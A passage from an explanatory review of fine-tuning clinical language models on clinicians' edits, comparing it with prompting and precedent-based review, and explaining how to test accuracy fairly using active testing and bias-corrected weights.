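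The editing is heavier than most clinicians would have time for. It lengthened Qwen's drafts from 107 words to 305 on average, and Gemma's drafts received about 25 atomic edits each. The 200 real notes from Irvine had fewer than four edited passages each, although the documents and the counting method differed.

The tagger, also based on GPT-5.5, read the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes, then listed and classified the edits. Jeong and colleagues compared its answers with those of clinicians:

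| Question | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts agreed unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 75% to 80%, depending on the drafting model | 63% to 65% |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

For Gemma's drafts, agreement on grounding was 78% (117 of 150 edits). On the last question, the tagger did about as well as random guessing would, since the test sample contained nearly equal numbers of edits it had called global and personal. The experts also found this question harder than the first, probably because they had to guess what most of their colleagues would do.

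To build the training set, Jeong and colleagues reversed the unsuitable edits and kept the rest. They removed ungrounded additions and restored draft text that the simulated clinician had deleted or replaced without support from the notes. In the potassium example, the model would still learn to write "vancomycin" instead of "antibiotics", but the target text would omit the potassium level. GPT-5.5 then repaired any broken sentences, though skipping this step made little difference in a test with Qwen.

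Reversing an ungrounded edit can restore a mistake that the clinician had corrected. If the draft states that a patient stopped smoking and the clinician knows from a conversation that this is false, the correction is ungrounded, and reversing it puts the false statement back into the training text. A team could instead exclude that sentence from the loss, so the model learns neither version.

### What happened after training

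Jeong and colleagues used SFT and LoRA to train each model on edited versions of its own drafts. They measured agreement with clinicians using MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in a model's summary with those in the clinician's. They calculated it on 100 admissions for which clinicians had already checked every claim in the clinician-written summary, and they removed the unsupported claims so that models would get no credit for guessing them. Another score, from 1 to 5, measured each summary's factual accuracy.

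| Training data | Gemma, MEDCON | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, MEDCON | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.229 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Ungrounded edits reversed | 0.355 | 3.16 | 0.371 | 3.32 |
| The same, with Claude Opus 4.8 as tagger | 0.357 | 2.68 | 0.373 | 2.85 |

Training on all the edits had the same effect on Llama, whose MEDCON rose from 0.290 to 0.363 while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Two other measures of groundedness also fell for all three models. Judged by MEDCON alone, the unfiltered edits would have seemed to work well.

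Reversing the ungrounded edits barely lowered MEDCON scores and restored most or all of the lost accuracy, with Gemma ending well above its base model. The filtered models also wrote longer summaries, which give more chances for error. Qwen's averaged 220 words, compared with 109 before training. Claude Opus 4.8 was a less effective tagger than GPT-5.5, but filtering with it still gave much better accuracy than no filtering.

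In another experiment with Qwen, Jeong and colleagues reversed only some of the ungrounded edits, chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 1.94 with none reversed to 2.40 with half reversed and 3.32 with all reversed, while MEDCON stayed between 0.371 and 0.382. The ungrounded edits therefore caused most of the harm and contributed very little of the benefit. This suggests that an imperfect tagger is worth using, although a real tagger may repeatedly miss the same kind of edit rather than miss edits at random.

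The problem also affects notes written without a model's help. When Jeong and colleagues trained the models on clinicians' original summaries, all three measures of groundedness fell for every model. A hospital that fine-tunes on its archive of finished notes runs the same risk, because clinicians write down things that appear nowhere else in the record.

Eight nurse practitioners then compared summaries from the trained and base models for ten admissions, judging only how well the earlier notes supported each summary. They considered the base model better grounded than the model trained on all edits in eight of the ten admissions. They rated the model trained with the ungrounded edits reversed as better than the base model in three admissions, equal in six and worse in one.

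Reversing the personal edits as well gave less consistent results. The nurse practitioners judged that version better in five admissions, equal in one and worse in four. On the automatic measures, Qwen and Llama scored highest for groundedness with this stricter filter, but their agreement with clinicians improved less. The tagger barely distinguished personal edits from global ones, so the filter probably removed useful corrections too. Ten admissions are too few to show which filter is better, but the evidence for removing ungrounded edits is much stronger than the evidence for removing personal ones.

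Personal edits may still help adapt a model to the person who made them. In their interview study, Guo and colleagues recommend tools that learn from a clinician's earlier edits in a controlled way. A hospital could keep a separate LoRA adapter for each department or even each clinician, though an individual adapter could also learn that clinician's bad habits. Jeong and colleagues leave this for future work.

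The experiment's main weakness is that a language model made the edits. GPT-5.5 worked from a finished summary, whereas a real clinician works from memory and under time pressure, and may introduce mistakes. The study covers only one type of document. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians could read at the time, in which case the tagger would have tagged some well-supported facts as ungrounded. Jeong and colleagues did not test DPO, which might do more damage than SFT on unfiltered edits, because it would train the model toward the version with the unsupported potassium level and away from the draft without it.

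### Permission to train on edits

A patient who lets a clinician record a visit so that software can write the note has not necessarily agreed to let a company train a model on the conversation. Clinicians in the interview study wanted clearer guidance on obtaining and documenting consent, and a standard process so that they would not have to handle it alone at every visit. Their requests concerned consent for recording and documentation. Training is a further use that patients would need explained separately to make an informed choice.

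In the United States, a vendor that handles identifiable records for a hospital may use them only as the federal HIPAA privacy rule and its contract with the hospital permit. Properly de-identified records fall outside the rule, but the vendor needs the hospital's permission to de-identify them for its own purposes. Whether a vendor can learn from a hospital's edits therefore depends largely on the contract, which also affects who else can study them. The data from the 30,000 visits that Jeong and colleagues analysed are de-identified but proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check the 45% estimate.

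Filtering also requires permission, because the tagger has to read the patient's earlier notes as well as the edit. MIMIC-III is licensed only to approved users, and Jeong and colleagues had to set up both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with the licence. A hospital that sends its own notes to an outside model for tagging needs an agreement that covers this use.

Deleting recordings soon after a visit protects patients' privacy, but it removes the evidence of what the model was given. The hospital would still have the draft and the final note, but could not tell whether an added symptom came from the conversation or from the clinician's own knowledge. One solution is to tag the edits before deleting the recording.

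## Which clinical tasks gain, and when a better prompt is enough

Fine-tuning on expert corrections usually makes a small model better at the corrected task. But writing a better prompt or switching to a newer model usually takes less of experts' time. Fine-tuning has helped most in extracting fixed fields from reports and in sorting text by a clear rule. It has helped little in drafting replies to patients, where clinicians themselves would write quite different replies. Most of the comparisons behind these findings used models from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show how large the gaps are today. In a comparison that included 2026 models, a newer model with only a prompt did as well as an older, fine-tuned one.

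### Extracting fields from reports

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on four sets of reports. The table gives the percentage of test reports in which every field matched the first annotator's labels:

| | Breast | Kidney | Prostate | Bone marrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 75.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 84.0 | 80.6 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
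| Llama-3.1 8B, prompt only | 42.9 | 75.0 | 28.5 | 76.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 91.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 90.0 |

Llama matched the second annotator after training on only 43 to 100 reports per dataset, but its lead over GPT-4 was small and uneven. Llama was ahead by five reports out of 72 on kidney reports, and GPT-4 was ahead by two out of 130 on prostate scans. GPT-4 was also tested with prompts that Liu and colleagues had written to maximize the open models' performance.

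The 34-point gain over untuned Llama is partly due to Llama's low starting score. On prostate scans, Llama got every field right in 28.5% of reports, while Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size, did so in 84.6% with the same prompt. Llama may have misread the reports, or read them correctly but answered in the wrong format, and fine-tuning can fix either problem. A team that picked the best untuned small model for each dataset would have started from an average of 77%, so fine-tuning Llama would have added about 13 points.

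The learning rate made a large difference. The average across the datasets was 89.3% at 10⁻⁴, 80.3% at 10⁻⁵ and 5.0% at 10⁻³, which was far worse than no training. The number of passes through the data and LoRA's rank and scaling mattered much less. Combining datasets also carried a risk. One model trained on all four averaged 85.5% but scored 73.6% on kidney reports, slightly below untuned Llama. Kidney reports made up only a tenth of its training data.

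### Classification, reasoning, summaries and triage

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared a prompt alone, SFT, and SFT followed by DPO. They used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each cell gives Llama's score first, then Mistral's:

| Task (training examples) | Prompt only | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
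| Does the passage describe a urinary infection? F1 (300) | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Exam questions on diagnosis and treatment, accuracy (4,095) | 7%, 22% | 28%, 33% | 36%, 40% |
| Summaries of discharge notes, rated 1 to 5 (4,500) | 4.11, 3.93 | 4.21, 3.98 | 4.34, 4.08 |
| Should a physician or an assistant answer this message? F1 (1,300) | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.66 |
| Is this message urgent? F1 (1,300) | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.85 |

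(For Mistral's SFT score on who should answer, the paper gives 0.52 in one place and 0.58 in another.)

Under the infection task's strict rule, the passage must mention both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. SFT nearly solved the task with 300 examples, and DPO added nothing. Because the rule fits in one sentence, a stronger model might need only that sentence in its prompt. The exam questions were much harder because the models had to answer without seeing any options. Even after SFT and DPO, they got most of the questions wrong.

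Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, while DPO teaches subtler patterns because it also uses wrong answers. This is plausible for the exam questions because the rejected answer was one of the exam's own wrong options, so DPO training showed the model which tempting diagnosis was incorrect. SFT did not provide that information.

This explanation is weaker for triage, because with only two possible answers, the right one already identifies the wrong one. Yet DPO raised Llama's F1 for choosing who should answer by 0.16. SFT may have changed the models too little. Savage and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 10⁻⁵, which was too low for the best results in Liu and colleagues' LoRA experiments. DPO also started from the finished SFT model, so it added more training as well as a different method. A longer SFT run at a higher learning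 rate would help separate these explanations.

The gains in summarisation are small and hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote the summaries that the models learned to imitate, an older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries, and GPT-4 then graded the results. The trained models may have learned to write more like GPT-4 without becoming more useful to a physician. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT across the tasks.

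### Replies to patients' messages

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, researchers at Dartmouth trained three models of about eight billion weights on 144,000 patient messages and the replies that clinicians had sent. To measure how much of each draft a clinician could keep, they had a judge model check whether the draft contained the content of each sentence in the clinician's own reply. If the clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has ten, and two match, recall is 2/5, precision is 2/10, and F1 is 0.27. The team treats this F1 as the share of editing that the draft saves, which assumes that adding and deleting text take equal effort.

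The researchers also tested two prompting methods. One described eight elements of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and a plan in case the patient gets worse. The other used retrieval to add the five most similar past messages and their replies.

Their own training method, TADPOLE, continues from the SFT model with DPO. A larger model takes replies written by the SFT model and produces two versions of each, one with more of a chosen element and one with less. DPO then trains the model to favour the first. The table gives average F1 for the three models:

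| Method | Replies by nurses with ample time | Replies to partly synthetic messages | Replies actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Prompt with the eight elements | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Retrieval | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| SFT | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

A prompt containing five similar exchanges scored within 0.01 of supervised fine-tuning on all 144,000 exchanges. On the nurses' replies, fine-tuning raised precision from 0.07 to 0.15 but lowered recall from 0.26 to 0.16, so clinicians would have less to delete from the drafts but more to add.

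SFT also copied the habits of busy clinicians. Only 5% of the replies actually sent contained a question about the patient's symptoms. Clinicians who had more time asked far more often, which brought the share of clinicians' replies with such a question to 36% across all three test sets. Only 2% of the SFT drafts contained one, compared with 29% of the TADPOLE drafts. With the prompt that described the eight elements, 26% of drafts contained one without any training, although the prompt did not raise the overall F1.

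Clinicians' replies differ so much that training that isn't tailored to one clinician may add little. When the team used one clinician's reply as a draft for another on 40 of the partly synthetic messages, the F1 was only 0.24. On all 100 messages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 with the eight elements in its prompt, and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.25. Training on one clinician's replies might help more, but the team did not test this.

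### Diagnosis with 2026 models

*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. In each of 207 radiology cases, the model had to pick a diagnosis from a list, given the patient's history and imaging findings. For the training data, a larger model from the same family wrote out the reasoning for 1,895 older cases, using the original radiologist's discussion of each case as a guide. The experiment therefore tests fine-tuning on machine-written reasoning, not on clinicians' corrections.

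| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.4% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | not tested |

Switching from gpt-oss-20b to Gemma 4 31B improved results as much as fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b did, and it required no training cases. Two commercial models did better still with only a prompt. The gains from fine-tuning are also less certain than they look, since Qwen's amounts to eight cases. The gain for gpt-oss may come partly from majority voting, which used 13 answers for the fine-tuned model and three for the untuned one.

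The two cases that only the fine-tuned Qwen model solved involved rare bone and joint diseases, and similar cases had appeared in its training set. Munim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helped mainly by exposing the model to such cases, not by improving its reasoning. If so, fine-tuning should help a hospital most with findings that appear in its own corrected examples. The model solved 93.2% of cases in at least one of three attempts, so a better way of choosing among its answers could raise its accuracy by up to five percentage points without more training.

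### Writing the correction into the prompt

A team can use its experts' corrections to improve the model's instructions instead of its weights. The kidney tumour project of Hein and colleagues, described in the introduction, did this over six rounds. Hein writes in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (2025) that the project's most useful product was a system for sorting errors. For each mismatch, the team recorded whether the model was wrong, the annotation was wrong, or none of the permitted answers fit. They also recorded whether the error mattered clinically.

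Many mismatches came from questions that the team had not settled, such as whether to record the removal of a kidney as "nephrectomy" or "resection" when the report calls it a "resection", or which result takes precedence when a report describes the same protein as both "positive" and "intact". Experts who answer such questions differently would produce contradictory training examples. Once the team agrees on a rule, they can apply it to every report by adding one sentence to the prompt.

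A new instruction can also cause new errors. After the team told the model to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history, it ignored history even when it was relevant to the current diagnosis. The team could read the model's explanations to find the instruction responsible, then rewrite it. With a fine-tuned model, they would instead have to find the training examples that caused the mistake.

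Some errors remained difficult. For example, reports from other hospitals might use "Specimen B" for what the cancer centre called "Specimen A", with nothing in the text to connect the two. But in the last round, 15 of the 28 remaining formatting errors came from failing to change "diffusely" to "diffuse", which a short script could do without a language model.

The structure of the prompt matters too. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models, without fine-tuning, on Dutch, English and Czech reports from three hospitals. The best method split the task into smaller questions, with later ones depending on earlier answers. For example, a model might first decide whether there is a tumour, and only then look for its size. This improved scores by 12.7% on average over a plain prompt. Adding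 three worked examples improved them by 5.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 13% for both methods.

With the best prompt for each task, the best model agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For melanoma reports, agreement was 0.81 between the model and the consensus and 0.76 between the experts. For sarcoma reports, it was 0.76 and 0.78. These figures are only roughly comparable, because settling disagreements removes some of the individual experts' mistakes from the consensus.

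### Whether to start from a medical model

Some developers train a general model further on medical text and release the result as a medical model. Most of the evidence suggests that these models don't need fewer corrections than general ones. In the three-country study, the medical models averaged 0.73, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for general models with at least four billion weights, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Liu and colleagues also tested two medical models, which got every field right in 39.1% and 16.7% of reports, compared with 55.8% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1 8B.

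One reason is the age of the clinical models. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-30B, a general model, with MeLLaMA-13B, an older clinical model based on Llama 2. Qwen did better on 11 of 12 measures across six clinical tasks, but it is also larger, so age isn't the only difference. MeLLaMA's developers used 129 billion tokens and 160 high-end graphics cards, and medical training on that scale is expensive to repeat for every new base model.

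Ronaghi and colleagues then tested whether the older model still had anything to contribute. For each possible next token, they calculated

score = ln p_general + (ln p_clinical − ln p_old)

The difference in brackets is what clinical training added to Llama 2. Including it improved Qwen's results on 8 of 12 measures, mostly by small amounts, but the share of radiology summaries judged free of risk fell from 65% to 57%. The clinical model had the most influence on the wording of decisions and the style of documentation, and almost none on terms for diagnoses and anatomy. Apparently, the general model's training had already covered the medicine but included less clinical writing.

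The most direct attack on medical models comes from Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* They use the phrase "specialisation fallacy" for the belief that medical models are inherently better. Their alternative, called steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question:

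h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, and α sets the strength of the change. Steering raised accuracy by three to five percentage points for every model tested.

But their results do little to support the paper's main claim. On 216 true-or-false questions, the medical model PubMedBERT had an accuracy of 0.81 without steering, and the best general model, Gemma 3 27B, had 0.79. With steering, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84. These gaps are only a few questions, but both favour the medical model. Steering also needs labelled examples. Ray and colleagues used 200 answered questions for each task type to calculate v.

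Fine-tuning on a hospital's own task can still help. Llama-3.1 8B outperformed both medical models before fine-tuning, then gained 34 points after training on at most a few hundred local reports per dataset.

### Past decisions as precedents

Clinicians' decisions can also be added to the prompt as precedents for later cases. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tried this with GPT-5-mini and the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The model had to assign each treatment to a line of therapy. For example, a switch to new drugs after a relapse starts a new line, while a transplant planned from the beginning may not. Each study sets its own rules for assigning lines. Before receiving any precedents, the model misjudged 56 of 780 treatment changes.

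The method also chooses which patients clinicians should review. It ignores the model's own confidence and relies on clinicians' earlier decisions about similar changes, such as adding a drug or repeating a regimen. If clinicians have judged n changes of one kind and called a of them new lines, the estimated rate of new lines is

r = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

When the model calls the next such change a new line, the first estimate of its chance of error, π, is 1 − r. When it does not, π is r. The method then takes into account how often clinicians have overturned the same call on the same kind of change, e times out of m:

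p = (e + 4π) / (m + 4)

Confidence in the call is 1 − p. A patient's score is the product of the confidences for all of their calls, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores.

Suppose clinicians have judged eight repeated regimens and called two of them new lines, so r is 3/10. The model calls the next repeat a new line, so π is 0.7. If clinicians have already overturned one of two such calls, p is (1 + 2.8)/6, or 0.63, and confidence is 0.37. If the patient's four other calls each have a confidence of 0.95, the patient's score is about 0.30.

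Oni and colleagues simulated the review using decisions that clinicians had already made. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before the unreviewed patients with any mistake made up only 5% of the whole group:

| Which patients clinicians review first | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest score from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
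| Only patients with mistakes (the ideal) | 29.8% |

The model's own confidence was a poor guide because it rated 96% of its calls at least 8 out of 10. The calculated scores also provided an estimate of the remaining errors, which a team could use to decide when to stop. This estimate was cautious, reaching 5% when the true figure was 2.1%.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the right patients to review. All the strategies returned clinicians' decisions to the model as precedents in the same way, and with random review these precedents appear to have helped little. The model's accuracy on the remaining patients was 68.8% after clinicians had reviewed 14% of the group and 71.0% after 42%. Selection is more useful here than in many of the training experiments described earlier because reviewing a patient corrects that patient's record immediately, even if the model learns nothing from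 the review.

Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of all changes but a third of the errors. The correct answer depended on whether the transplant was planned or followed a relapse. The record often did not make this clear, and neither precedents nor fine-tuning can supply the missing fact.

### Reasons to train anyway

Liu and colleagues recommend small fine-tuned models because hospitals can keep their records in-house, avoid the fees of commercial services and control when the model changes, but an untuned open model offers the same advantages. Privacy is a reason to fine-tune only if no model the hospital can run does well enough with a prompt. This was often the case with the small models of 2024, but it may be less common now that a model like Gemma 4 31B needs only about 18 gigabytes of memory when compressed.

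A small fine-tuned model is cheaper to run than a large one, and this saves more money when a hospital has a million reports than when it has 500. The computing cost of training is minor, and was only $6 for the Emory model. Expert time can cost much more. Labelling 100 reports takes about three hours when the labels are simple, but would take 77 hours at the pace of the oncologists in *CancerGUIDE*. A team that relies on prompts also needs labelled reports for testing, so the extra labelling cost of fine-tuning comes only from the training labels.

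Fixed versions matter because changing the model can change the data. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two versions of GPT-5.4 choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories for the same 1,500 discharge summaries. Switching from the small version to the full one changed the answer for close to half of the notes, while rewording the prompt changed it for about one in eight. An ordinary update may have a smaller effect than this change of size, but it could still make the reasons for admission in a research database appear to shift suddenly. Any downloaded model avoids this, whether or not the hospital has fine-tuned it.

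Local definitions are a stronger reason to train. In Liu and colleagues' bone marrow task, the prompt already explained which biopsies the study could use. The patient had to have myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood disorders, with no earlier treatment and none of several other diseases, and the sample could not come from another hospital. With this prompt, Llama got every field right in 76.6% of reports. Fine-tuning raised this to 89.4%, so the examples taught the model something the written definition had not. GPT-4 reached 86.7% with the same prompt, so a more capable model could use the definition much better without training.

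Some labels need clearer definitions before anyone trains a model on them. Murin asked the models to mark 17 items in each note as "yes", "no" or "not documented". Differently worded prompts often produced different answers, but most of the disagreement disappeared when "no" and "not documented" counted as the same answer. Training examples could teach this distinction, but only if the experts apply it consistently.

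### Features of a task that predict a gain

Fine-tuning is most promising when a well-prompted model keeps making the same kind of mistake, the record contains the right answer, and experts agree on what that answer is. Extracting data from pathology reports often meets these conditions. Drafting replies to patients usually does not, because good clinicians may write different replies and the right one may depend on information outside the record.

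Before training anything, a team can estimate the possible gain by sorting the model's errors by cause. Suppose a prompted model gets 60 of 500 reports wrong. In 25 of them, the experts had never agreed on the rule, in 15 the report does not contain the answer, and in 20 the model misreads phrases that local pathologists use often. If the experts agree on the rule and the team adds it to the prompt, accuracy could rise from 88% to 93%. Fine-tuning could then fix at most the 20 misread reports, raising accuracy to 97%. To correct the other 15, the team would have to give the model more of the patient's record.

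If an expert can state a rule in a sentence, the team should try putting that sentence in the prompt first. Training examples are more useful for rules that experts apply consistently but struggle to put into words, and for long lists of local phrases that would make a prompt unwieldy. Fine-tuning is more likely to help with rare diagnoses if the training set includes similar cases.

Finally, the gain depends on which models the hospital can use. Before asking experts for hundreds of corrections, a team can test the best model it can use on its labelled development reports with the revised prompt. If that model makes few repeated mistakes, fine-tuning has little to correct.

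## Testing whether reliability improved or the examples were only fitted

Fine-tuning nearly always raises a model's score on reports like those the experts corrected. But it can also make the model slightly worse on the many reports nobody corrected, and a test built from corrected reports won't show this. A fair test uses a random sample of reports that the team set aside before the first round of corrections, with labels from more than one person. It also needs several hundred reports, because a test on 100 is too small to detect a change of a few percentage points.

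### A higher score from a worse model

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 reports, of which 10% are hard for the model. An uncertainty rule picks 500 of them for testing, and 80% of those are hard. Fine-tuning then has this effect:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard reports | 60% | 80% | 400 | 200 |
| 9,000 easy reports | 98% | 95% | 180 | 450 |
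| All 10,000 reports | 94.2% | 93.5% | 580 | 650 |
| 500 selected reports | 67.6% | 83.0% | 162 | 85 |

Accuracy on the selected reports rises by more than 15 points, yet the hospital has 70 more wrong reports than before. Easy reports outnumber hard ones nine to one, so losing 3 points on them adds more errors than gaining 20 points on the hard ones removes. If the team could tell the two kinds apart in advance, it could send only the hard reports to the new model, which would cut the total to 380 errors.

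*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) distinguishes statistical bias, which comes from scoring a model on cases that were not chosen at random, from overfitting bias, which comes from scoring it on its own training examples, which it fits better than new ones. Selected cases usually make a model look worse than it is (67.6% instead of 94.2% in the example), while training examples make it look better. A score on the corrected cases contains both biases, and they need different remedies. Researchers often ignore statistical bias. Among 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images, Farquhar and colleagues found only two that mentioned it, and neither corrected it.

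### Undoing the selection with weights

A team that knows how likely each report was to be selected can remove the statistical bias. In the example, the rule picked 400 of the 1,000 hard reports and 100 of the 9,000 easy ones, so each selected hard report stands for 2.5 reports and each selected easy report stands for 90. After fine-tuning, the model is right on 320 of the selected hard reports and 95 of the easy ones. That gives 320 × 2.5 + 95 × 90 = 9,350 correct reports out of 10,000, or 93.5%. The old model was right on 240 of the hard reports and 98 of the easy ones, which gives 240 × 2.5 + 98 × 90 = 9,420, or 94.2%.

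The corrected figures are right on average but imprecise. One more mistake on an easy report would lower the estimate by 0.9 points, which is more than the difference between the two models. The margin of error is about 3.9 points either way, compared with 2.2 for 500 random reports. These 500 selected labels therefore measure overall accuracy only as precisely as about 160 random ones would.

In a real project, each report's chance of selection changes whenever the model retrains or a report leaves the pool. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for this situation. If the pool has N reports, the budget is M labels, and the report picked in position m had a probability q of being picked at that moment, its weight is

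v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the wrongly answered reports, divided by the number of reports picked, M. For the first of 100 picks from a pool of 10,000, a report with the ordinary 1 in 10,000 chance of selection gets a weight of 1. A report that the selection rule made five times as likely to be picked gets a weight of 0.21, and one that it made a fifth as likely gets 4.96. Farquhar and colleagues call this method LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator) and proved that it gives the true error rate on average, provided that every unlabelled report had some chance of selection.

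Most selection rules break that condition because they always take the highest-scoring reports. If the rule in the example could pick only hard reports, the weighted estimate would leave out every error on an easy report, because weighting cannot recover errors on reports that the rule could never pick. As a result, the estimated error rate would fall from 4.0% to 2.0% while the true rate rose from 5.8% to 6.5%.

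One solution is to pick some of the reports completely at random, for example one in every ten. A report that the rule would not have chosen then gets a weight of about ten. But a set of 100 labels contains only about ten such reports, and the estimate depends almost entirely on them. A team that can label more random reports than that may as well draw a separate random test set.

The weights do not remove overfitting bias. If the model was trained on the selected reports, its accuracy on both the hard and the easy ones is inflated, and so is the reweighted estimate for the whole collection. Farquhar and colleagues also tried using the weights during training. This helped simple linear models but slightly harmed small neural networks, apparently because the emphasis on hard cases had been counteracting some of the overfitting. They did not test language models, but their results give no reason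 to use the weights outside evaluation.

### Choosing test reports on purpose

When test labels are very expensive, a team can select test cases deliberately and then correct for the selection. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model, called a surrogate, to find cases that the tested model probably gets wrong, because these contribute most to the error rate. If the surrogate gives the tested model's answer a probability of 0.3, the case gets a selection score of 0.7. The program then draws cases at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and applies the LURE weights to correct for the selection.

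On simpler image-recognition tasks, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder one about half. Choosing test examples by the tested model's own uncertainty worked poorly, and in one experiment it did worse than random sampling because the model was confident about some of its mistakes. The BALD score, which avoids ambiguous cases when choosing training examples, also did badly. Labeling an ambiguous report may teach the model little, but the model's mistakes on such reports still count toward its error rate.

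Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied the method to Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on tasks such as judging the tone of film reviews. The surrogate was a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. In the median case, the estimate's error was 32% lower than with random sampling.

Active testing did badly for one combination of model and dataset, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss for the tested model, 75% were mislabeled. Because active testing looks for examples the model gets wrong, it also picks up labeling errors, so a clinical team that uses it should have another expert read every case where the model and the label disagree.

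Inexpensive machine labels can make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model's labels for every test case to check whether the experts' sample was unusually hard. Suppose the tested model disagrees with the strong model's labels on 8% of all reports but on 10% of a random sample that the experts read. The sample was apparently harder than average, so the method subtracts some or all of the 2-point difference from the error rate that the experts measured. A setting called λ controls how much it subtracts. Subtracting all of the difference helps when the error estimates from the experts' labels and the strong model's labels have a correlation above about 0.5, and subtracting half helps above about 0.25. The strong model's mistakes do not bias the result, because its labels only adjust for the difficulty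 of the sample.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested this on tables of numbers and on images, and none of the three studies used clinical text. A random sample is simpler and works equally well for every later model. Active testing makes more sense when an expert needs most of an hour to label one example, as the oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* did.

### Setting up the comparison

The team selects the test reports before the first round of corrections and sets them aside. Nobody uses them to improve the prompt, choose settings or decide when to stop.

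All of a patient's reports belong on the same side of the train-test split. Follow-up reports often repeat earlier ones almost word for word, so a model could do well on the report of a patient's fifth scan because it trained on the report of the fourth.

Splitting by date shows whether the model still works after practice changes. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) took its training examples from 773 liver CT reports written between 2008 and 2014 and tested on 325 reports from 2015 to 2017. The share of reports describing a fatty liver rose from 20% to 29% between the two periods, a change that a random split would have hidden. A date split can still put the same patient in both sets, since someone scanned in 2014 may return in 2015. The team can score returning patients separately, because the hospital will also see such patients when it uses the model.

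To learn whether the selection rule helped, the team needs to train a second model on randomly chosen reports, using the same base model and settings. The comparison is fairest when experts spend the same amount of time labeling each set, even if the number of labels differs, because selected cases often take longer. The team then scores four systems on the locked reports: the base model with its original prompt, the base model with the best prompt, the model trained on random cases, and the model trained on selected cases. Afterward, the team can add the random labels to the training data for the final version.

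One training run of each kind is not enough. Lin and colleagues repeated their experiments on five random draws of 32 training reports. Ordinary fine-tuning of PubMedBERT, a small biomedical model, gave a macro-averaged F1 of 58.6% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by 10 points. Their own method, which also starts from PubMedBERT, had a standard deviation of only 2 points.

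### Whose labels count as correct

Liu and colleagues said their fine-tuned Llama model reached human-level performance because it matched the first annotator at least as well as a second annotator did. The first annotator apparently labelled the training reports too, since Liu and colleagues mention second annotators only for the test sets. If so, the model was trained on up to several hundred of that person's labels. The second annotator had written instructions and training in each dataset's annotation criteria, but these may not have covered all of the first annotator's habits. The "human-level" result could then partly reflect how closely the model fitted one annotator's habits.

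Suppose 10% of reports have two equally defensible readings. The first annotator always chooses one reading, the second always chooses the other, and both label every other report correctly. Measured against the first annotator's labels, a model that learns the first annotator's habit scores 100% and the second annotator scores 90%, although neither is more accurate.

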